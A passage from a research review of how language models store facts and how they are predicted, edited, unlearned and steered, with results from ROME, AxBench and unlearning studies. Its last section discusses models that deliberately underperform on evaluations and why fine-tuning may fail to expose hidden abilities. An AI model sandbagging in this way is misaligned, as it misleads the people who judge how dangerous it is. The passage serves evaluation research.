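It also applies only to the best possible predictor, which GPT-5.1 may not be. Even if I = 0, a tool could help a weaker predictor by highlighting something the ten decisions already imply. The result for the simple program suggests that GPT-5.1 did not extract all the information in those decisions. Some of the three to five points may therefore come from better use of existing evidence rather than new information from inside the model.

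### How far a planted rule resembles a fact

Training puts both planted rules and stored facts into the parameters, and the prompt states neither. But the prompt contains all the details to which a planted rule applies, so the tool only has to find which ones matter. When a model recalls where Oasis first played, the answer has to come from the parameters. A gradient might show that the word "Oasis" strongly affects the output without showing whether the model has stored the club's name.

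Examples are also more informative about rules than about facts. Ten decisions about cars help predict the eleventh because one rule governs them all, but ten answers about bands are little help in predicting whether the model stores another band's first venue. They could still show a pattern in which questions the model answers correctly, such as those that start from the band or concern famous bands. The study is therefore better evidence about predicting a general condition for recall than about detecting a particular fact. It also covers only one small model, fine-tuned for a simple task.

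### Rating questions by what they demand

Inputs and outputs alone can predict success on a much wider range of tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applies something close to Voudouris and colleagues' proposal to measure a task's difficulty separately from the tested system's results.

A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, following instructions written for the study. Each scale runs from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover knowledge of broad fields, and two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Each question also received a rating for how hard its answer would be to guess.

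Comparing a system's abilities with a question's demands gives a rough prediction of whether the system will answer correctly. If its abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, it will probably fail because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4. For more accurate predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical model for each of 15 language models, the strongest of which was OpenAI's o1. Each statistical model used a question's demand ratings to estimate the probability that its language model would answer correctly.

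They compared this with two predictors that used the text of the question. One averaged numerical representations of its words, and the other was a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives average AUC-ROC, with more weight for the more accurate language models:

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Word representations | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
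| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

The demand ratings were no better than the fine-tuned Llama on familiar tasks, but they were more reliable on new ones. The mechanistic results show the same pattern, although the ratings use no information from inside the model. A predictor seems to work better on new inputs when it relies on properties that affect success, whether internal variables or features of the question. The ratings were also well calibrated, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks.

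The scores for simulation (0.931) and demand ratings (0.747) come from different tests, so they don't show which method is more accurate. Huang and colleagues judged answers to one kind of question with access to the model's activations, while Zhou and colleagues predicted results on whole benchmarks that their predictor had not been trained on. The mix of questions also affects the scores, because a set with many very easy and very hard questions is easier to rank.

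For recall, the main limitation is that two questions with identical ratings get identical predictions. "Where did Oasis first play?" and "Which band first played at the Boardwalk?" would probably get similar ratings for knowledge on these scales, so the predictor would give them similar chances of success and fail to predict the reversal curse. A tester could add a scale for the direction of the question, but would first need a reason to think that direction matters.

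### Adding a system's tendencies

Demand ratings describe what a system can do, so they may miss failures that arise from how it tends to behave. One such tendency is to answer questions without the necessary knowledge. If the tendency is too weak, the model withholds answers it could give, and if it is too strong, the model invents them. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, represent this with an ideal band for each question:

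p = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

θ is the strength of the system's tendency, b₁ and b₂ are the lower and upper limits of the band, the parameter a controls how steeply success falls off at those limits, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first σ is small when the tendency is too weak, and the second when it is too strong. The constant A makes the probability 1 in the middle of the band, and the probability is about one half at the limits.

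Romero-Alvarado and colleagues rated questions from six existing benchmarks for three tendencies. Adding these ratings to the 18 ratings for demands improved prediction slightly. For questions from benchmarks used in training, AUC-ROC rose by 0.0015, which could easily be chance. For a benchmark left out of training, it rose by 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models.

Later work covers more tendencies but does not yet show how useful they are. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides instructions and questions for 28 of them. When a language model rated the questions on a seven-level scale, both limits of the band matched the intended ones exactly in 30.5% of cases, and both were within one level in 83.2%. Ratings this rough might be adequate for averages over many questions, but they leave considerable uncertainty about any single question.

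### Predicting from a name alone

If early layers retrieve much of what a model stores about a subject when they process its name, the state at the name should indicate how well the model will answer questions about that subject. Gottesman and Geva (2024) tested this with a probe in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*. They gave models the text "This document describes" followed by a name, and took the average of the states at the end of the name across three layers, about three quarters of the way through the network. The probe took this average and predicted the share of questions about the subject that the model would answer correctly.

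The study used 3,472 subjects, with about five questions each, and tested the probe on subjects it had not seen in training. For six models from the GPT-2, Pythia, LLaMA-2 and Vicuna families, with up to 13 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.58 to 0.68. The number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page correlated with actual accuracy at 0.32 at most.

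Popularity is an easy predictor to beat when it is measured by raw page visits, because a model's knowledge of a subject doesn't grow in proportion to them. Gottesman and Geva also tested the logarithm of popularity. The probe still predicted better, but when the task was to predict the accuracy of biographies written by Vicuna 13B, its lead was only 0.66 to 0.65.

The probe gives one estimate per subject. It might predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but that doesn't show whether the model has stored which military academy he attended. In the Oasis case, a high score would suggest that the model stores a good deal about the band, but wouldn't show whether that includes the Boardwalk.

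The probe can also predict badly when something after the name changes. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA-2 7B on paragraphs about one subject at a time, which made the model worse at questions about others. Across the 85 other subjects they examined, average accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, while the probe's average predicted accuracy rose from 46% to 49%.

However, when the researchers moved states from an intermediate layer directly to the second-to-last layer, accuracy returned almost to its original level. The fine-tuned model still retrieved the information, but its later layers suppressed it. In the small models studied by Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, further training seemed to destroy old facts. A tester who saw only the lower scores could not have told whether the information had been suppressed or destroyed. In this case, the internal measure correctly indicated what the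 model still stored, even though it was wrong about the model's behaviour.

### Access, cost and prior knowledge

The methods differ as much in what they require as in how well they predict:

| Method | Access to the tested model | Needed beforehand | Work for each new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Token probabilities | Little or nothing | One ordinary answer |
| Correctness probe | Activations | Examples of right and wrong answers | At most one ordinary answer |
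| Counterfactual simulation | Activations, with the ability to change them | A tested mechanism and correctly answered questions | One answer for every prompt that receives the saved state |
| Gradient methods, as in the hidden-rule test | Parameters and activations | A few observed decisions | Applying the inferred rule |
| Demand ratings | Inputs and outputs | Rating instructions and thousands of graded answers | Rating the question with another language model |
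| Entity probe | Activations | Graded answers about many subjects | Processing one name |

Counterfactual simulation takes the most computation per prediction. With 20 prompts and a 10-token answer, it takes about 200 runs of the network, compared with 10 for an ordinary answer. Huang and colleagues did not try it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model because of the computation required. But it needs no examples of wrong answers, which is an advantage when errors are rare or hard to find.

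Demand ratings take a lot of preparation, but they can be reused. Once the questions are rated, Zhou and colleagues can train a predictor for another language model in about 4 seconds on a laptop processor, if they have that model's graded answers. The fine-tuned Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model. A tester can also use the ratings to decide which questions are too risky to give the model, whereas simulation can only be used after the model has answered.

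The choice of method often depends on access to the model. If a company keeps its model's parameters private, outsiders can still use demand ratings, and they can use confidence if the company reveals token probabilities. The company itself could use demand ratings to select questions on which the model is likely to fail, then use counterfactual simulation to check the model's answers to them. We don't yet know how much the simulation would add, because none of these studies compares the two methods on the same model and questions.

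## Which specification gives better control

Developers also want to change what a model does with its stored facts, for example by correcting or removing one. Barez and colleagues organise their survey around whether understanding how models work makes the models safer. Answering this for stored knowledge means comparing methods that rely on a known mechanism with methods someone could choose from inputs and outputs alone, such as fine-tuning on the desired answers or adding an instruction to the prompt.

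Suppose that an old poster turns up, showing that Oasis first played at a different club, and a developer wants to correct the model. A good correction meets four criteria:

- It works across rewordings, so the model names the new club however the user asks about the first gig.
- It spares unrelated facts, such as where Blur first played.
- It carries over to connected facts, so the walk for an Oasis fan now goes past the new club.
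- It survives further training on other text.

A method can easily meet one criterion while failing another. For example, a model that names the new club whenever it is asked about any band's first gig passes the test on reworded questions but fails the test on unrelated facts.

### Rewriting a single fact

Causal tracing had pointed to the middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject's name. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used this result to design Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes one matrix in one of these layers so that the subject's name retrieves a new attribute.

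The matrix, W, is the second one in the layer. It turns the list of match strengths into the output that the layer adds to the state. ROME treats the whole list as a single key k and the output as its value v, so that v = Wk. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the subject's key, k\*, by running the name through the model after various short random texts and averaging the match strengths at its last token.
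2. Find a new value, v\*, by searching for an output that makes the model give the new answer. The search also tries to keep the model's predictions after "[subject] is a" the same, so that the subject doesn't turn into something else.
3. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

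Multiplying W_new by k\* gives v\*, because the denominator cancels. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer normally receives. Including C reduces the change along directions that many other keys use.

For example, suppose that a key has two numbers and a value has one. The subject's key is (1, 1), it currently produces 0, and the new value is 10. Any additions to the two weights that sum to 10 would work. If C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the first number tends to be much larger in magnitude than the second across other keys. The formula therefore adds 1 to the first weight and 9 to the second. The value for another subject with the key (1, 0) changes by only 1, compared with 5 if the edit had split the change evenly.

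Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements, such as the claim that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table shows results for 2,000 edits to GPT-J. The first two columns give the share of cases in which the new answer became more probable than the old one. The last column gives the share in which the correct answer for similar subjects stayed more probable than the new one.

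| Method | Original wording | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.6% | 47.9% | 78.6% |
| MEND, a second network that predicts weight changes | 97.4% | 53.6% | 53.9% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the new answer, but the model then also gave that answer for most of the similar subjects. Limiting the weight changes protected those subjects, but the edit often failed when the wording changed. Only ROME did well on both similar subjects and changed wording. The scoring is lenient, since an answer with a probability of 2% scores higher than one with 1% even if the model would write neither.

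Knowing the mechanism improved control here, at least on the first two criteria. The location of the edit seems to be part of the reason. When Meng and colleagues tried different layers and tokens in GPT-2 XL, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers. The formula probably also helped, because it protects other keys in a way that the fine-tuning methods don't. It applies to any matrix that maps keys to values, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) uses it on Mamba, a type of language model that isn't a transformer.

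The edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's answers about the Space Needle doesn't change which landmark it gives for Seattle, so a developer has to make two edits to change both. This fits the evidence from the reversal curse that models store the two directions separately.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

ROME edits the same layer for every fact, chosen from tracing results averaged over many facts. For a single fact, tracing often identifies a different layer. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, then editing the layer it identifies should work better than editing another.

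Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact, edited it with ROME at nine different layers, and measured success as

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new answer. They then calculated how much of the variation in success they could explain. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's usual layer in GPT-J, edits were even slightly *less* successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there.

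ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain in that comparison. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average. Much of the variation was left unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gains came from an artificial task that closely copied the tracing procedure.

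Their suggested explanation is that many layers could store a fact, but only some happen to. An edit in another layer can then override the stored fact. Suppose later layers add 5 to the score of "Seattle" and an edit at layer 6 adds 9 to the score of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", but the later layers still add 5 to "Seattle". If this is right, an edit can produce all the intended outputs without removing the original fact.

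Hase and colleagues still see some value in tracing. It helped to identify the last token of the subject as the place to intervene, and ROME does work better there on average. But using tracing to choose a layer for each fact failed. A general account of the mechanism was therefore useful in designing the method, but details about individual facts added almost nothing to its success. Some researchers now skip tracing individual facts. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer without any tracing of its own.

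### Connected facts

An edit that works when the prompt is reworded may still leave the model's knowledge inconsistent. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces six tests for this, using the example of an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Example after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Nicholas now has Prince as a sibling. |
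| Chain that continues from the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include that of Nicholas. |
| Chain that leads to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Nicholas. |
| Another name for the subject | Prince Roger Nelson also has the new brother. |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister. |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother stays the same. |

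The scores cover only edits that succeeded and test questions for which the model already had the necessary facts. Even so, three editing methods, including ROME, averaged between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. The edits nearly always carried over to another name for the subject, but the methods scored much lower on the other tests. In GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 26.5% on logical consequences and about 38% on each kind of chain.

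ROME also scored only 37.6% on other facts about the same subject, all of which the model had answered correctly before the edit. This does not contradict Meng and colleagues' finding that ROME spares similar subjects, because the two tests cover different facts. Meng and colleagues checked whether an edit to Curie's profession changed the profession of other physicists, while Cohen and colleagues checked whether an edit to one of Prince's attributes changed his others. Since ROME changes what the subject's name retrieves, the subject's other attributes are most at risk.

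Consistency was harder to achieve for well-known subjects, perhaps because more facts depend on them. ROME's score on logical consequences in GPT-J was 53.8% for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for facts about popular subjects.

The best method put the new fact in the prompt and changed no parameters. Cohen and colleagues stated the fact in a sentence that began "Imagine that" and then asked the question. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on randomly chosen facts, this method averaged 82.5%, compared with 48.7% for ROME. Across all the sets of facts, it beat ROME by 29 points in LLaMA and by more than 10 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. When the prompt failed, these two models most often declined to answer, whereas ROME's failures were more often wrong answers or unrelated text.

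Knowing the mechanism did not give better control here, although it may explain why. ROME only ensures that the model produces the right next word, and Shi's experiments suggest that an edited model often lacks a representation of the new answer that it can use in a second step. Putting the fact in the prompt supplies that representation automatically.

A correction in a prompt works only when the prompt includes it, and even then the stored fact can compete with it, as "Warsaw" did with "London". A company that controls the prompt can accept these weaknesses when it wants to update a fact, but it can't rely on a prompt to remove a dangerous fact from a model that others will run.

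The problem of connected facts isn't settled. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) attributes the side effects of editing mainly to correlations between facts in the model's internal representations, which may not match the connections a person would expect. If so, a developer can't work out which facts to check just by thinking about the subject. Researchers were still proposing new methods in June 2026, when *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) appeared.

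### Removing a fact so that it stays removed

A developer can train a model to stop giving certain answers, and the model may then pass every test of its outputs. But a little further training can bring the answers back, so the fourth criterion is the difficult one.

The additive account of recall suggests why retraining a model on a few suppressed facts can also restore others. Suppose the early layers still retrieve each dangerous fact and give the correct answer a score of 9, while "I don't know" scores 6. Training to suppress the answers might add one shared adjustment in the later layers that subtracts 5 from each, leaving them at 4. If later training reverses that adjustment for a few facts, it also reverses it for the rest, and every correct answer returns to 9 without the model having to relearn the other facts.

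To test whether a model has lost the facts it was supposed to forget, researchers retrain it on half of them and then ask about the other half. If the facts are independent of each other and the model has lost them, learning the first half shouldn't help it answer questions about the second.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, used this test to compare places to edit in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. Their main task was to change the sport that a model associates with 16 or 64 athletes, for example from basketball to baseball. They trained the models on the new answers, with further training terms to preserve other facts and ordinary text prediction. The training procedure was the same each time, but they varied which parameters it could change:

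- all of them
- those that causal tracing and a similar method ranked as most important for the output
- the feed-forward layers that look up the athlete's sport
- various random or general selections, such as all feed-forward layers.

Guo and colleagues found the lookup layers by training probes to read the athlete's sport and choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. These layers are the enrichment stage that Geva and colleagues described. Guo and colleagues say that tracing instead tends to pick out later components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer.

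Editing the lookup layers gave the most robust results. When the test changed from sentence completion to multiple-choice questions, only these edits still worked well, beating the others by more than 40 percentage points. After retraining on half of the athletes, models edited at the places chosen by tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts about the other half. Models edited at the lookup layers recovered about 20%, some of which could be guessing, since there were only three sports.

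Probes gave similar results. After edits guided by tracing, a probe could still read the original sport almost perfectly in the early layers. After edits to the lookup layers, it found the original sport least often. This evidence is less independent than the other results because the researchers had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers.

Guo and colleagues present their work as a reply to Hase and colleagues, but both studies find that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. Guo and colleagues report that edits based on it often did no better than training the whole model, and sometimes did worse. The studies differ on whether *any* knowledge of location helps. Hase and colleagues mostly judged an edit by the probability of the new answer, which can rise whether the edit replaces the old knowledge or only overrides it. Editing the lookup layers shows an advantage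 when the test uses another format or further training, so the advantage depends on how the edit is judged as well as how the location is found.

The result for retraining comes from one task. When the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, models relearned the original sport too easily wherever the edit was made, because retraining on half of the players teaches a rule that covers the rest. With more varied facts, the models relearned almost nothing, again regardless of location. Editing the lookup layers still had an advantage on multiple-choice questions about those facts.

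Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Hong and colleagues measured the traces of knowledge that remained in models' activations after attempts to remove it. Even when Hong's group targeted the feed-forward layers that contained these traces, it found no practical method that erased them. So for a limited set of simple facts, a better account of the mechanism made removal more robust than fine-tuning chosen by behaviour alone, but it hasn't made removal reliable.

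### Leaving the fact out of training

Developers can instead keep the model from ever storing the fact by removing documents about a dangerous subject from the pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models. Tamper resistance is especially important for these models because their parameters are public, so anyone can train them further.

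To filter training data, a developer only has to recognise the relevant documents. They don't need a theory of how the model retrieves facts, or to find every place where it stores one. Those places may differ from one wording to another and between a fact and its reverse, and if an edit misses one, the model can still retrieve the fact from there. If the model never learned the fact, there is nothing to retrieve, and retraining on some of the missing facts can't restore the others unless they follow from what it has just learned. Guo and colleagues mention a formal definition of unlearning under which removal succeeds if the resulting model matches one trained without the data.

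However, filtering cannot change a model that has already been trained, and training a new one takes far more compute than an edit. Filtering also removes more than its target. No one could remove the capital of France from the training data without removing much else, and a filter for dangerous chemistry might remove useful chemistry too. A model trained on filtered data can still read a dangerous fact in its prompt, learn it from new documents, or infer it from harmless facts that the filter let through.

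Filtering the training data seems the better choice for removing a whole subject that a developer can identify before training, since its success doesn't depend on a correct and complete account of the mechanism. Editing the lookup layers is better suited to removing a few facts from an existing model.

### Steering compared with prompting

Steering leaves the parameters alone. In its simplest form, it changes the model's state h during a run to

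h + αw,

where w is a direction that represents some concept and α is the strength. One way to find w is to average the states from texts about the concept and subtract the average from other texts. Another is to take a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared such methods with prompting and fine-tuning in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The task was to work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. They drew up sets of 500 concepts, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean,

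3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

which counts as 0 if any rating is 0. An answer that mentions the bridge and is fluent but ignores the instruction therefore scores 0, although the ordinary average of 2, 2 and 0 would be 1.33. This matters for steering, because a large α can force the concept into the text and ruin everything else.

Prompting did best and fine-tuning came second. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive. Among methods that change activations, only a new one introduced by Wu and colleagues came close to fine-tuning and prompting. It learned its directions from labelled examples. Activations were more useful for detecting whether a text contained a concept, and the simple difference between averages was among the best methods for that task.

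Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) later revised part of this ranking in *Steering LLMs?*. They suspected that the sparse autoencoders had done badly because their features were poorly labelled. Researchers usually use a language model to infer what each feature represents. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features in Gemma 2 with users' tags on online forum posts, so that a feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They then kept only the features that also appeared to influence the output. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but still did not match prompting.

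Some of the improvement may come from the choice of strength rather than from better labels. Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each feature, whereas the original benchmark used one strength for all features. They also kept only the 50 best matches from each set of candidates, so their result applies to concepts for which a good feature exists. A user who wants some other concept may not find a good feature for it.

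Prompting still ranks first in both studies, and it requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers had trained the model to follow instructions. That training explains the result, but the result is just as useful to someone choosing a method. Steering has a clearer role where instructions are unreliable, such as when a user writes prompts designed to get around them, though the benchmark didn't test this.

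Making a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge is also different from making it recall where the bridge is. The evidence on recall is less one-sided. Scaling down an attention head and rewording the prompt each had a large effect on whether a model followed a false statement about a capital, but these results came from different models, so they don't show which approach is stronger.

### Bringing out what a model can do

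Sometimes a developer wants to find out everything a model can do, to judge how dangerous it is. Prompting may not be enough if the model tends to underperform. The developer can then fine-tune it on some examples of the task and test it on others.

To measure how well this works, researchers need a model whose ability they already know. They can use one whose performance depends, through its training, on a known cue in the prompt. Suppose that it answers 80% of a set of questions correctly with the cue and 10% without it. If fine-tuning on other questions raises its score without the cue to 73%, the method has closed

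(73 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 90%

of the gap. Without the cue as a reference, nobody could tell whether 73% was close to the model's limit. The measure is only as good as the resemblance between this planted weakness and one that arises in some other way, which may be harder to remove.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists three conditions that must hold for fine-tuning to reveal an ability, and each can fail. First, a model that would underperform on the test must also underperform on the training examples, or training has nothing to correct. Second, training must penalize underperformance. Third, training must remove the behaviour.

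The first can fail when examples are few. If a developer trains on five of ten dangerous tasks, a model that underperforms on only one of the ten may do so on one of the five left out of training. It can also fail because the training text differs from the test text. A model trained on human-written answers may behave differently when it continues its own text, which it can often recognise.

The second condition fails when people can't show or recognise good performance. A model trained to imitate human examples isn't trained to exceed them, and a model rewarded by human judges can do less than its best without losing reward whenever the judges can't tell the difference. People may also demonstrate the wrong strategy. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the experts might do worse than it could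 with its own methods. The third condition can fail if the model needs more examples than the developer has.

Facts complicate the test because fine-tuning can teach them. If the training examples contain the tested fact, a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the model had already stored it. A tester therefore has to train on some facts and test on others, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their invented people. Fine-tuning can also fail to retrieve facts that the model has stored. The low scores of Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography models greatly underestimated what the parameters held. The test can also destroy stored facts, as fine-tuning did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments.

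Developers choose fine-tuning for this purpose because of its effect on behaviour, and it works without any account of how the model retrieves a fact. Knowing the mechanism is more useful when fine-tuning fails, because it can help explain why. If training never linked the facts to the name in the question, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's single-biography models, the developer should try inputs closer to the original text. If the model still retrieves the facts but its later layers suppress them, as in the LLaMA-2 models that Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned, the developer should assume that the model could soon give the answers again.
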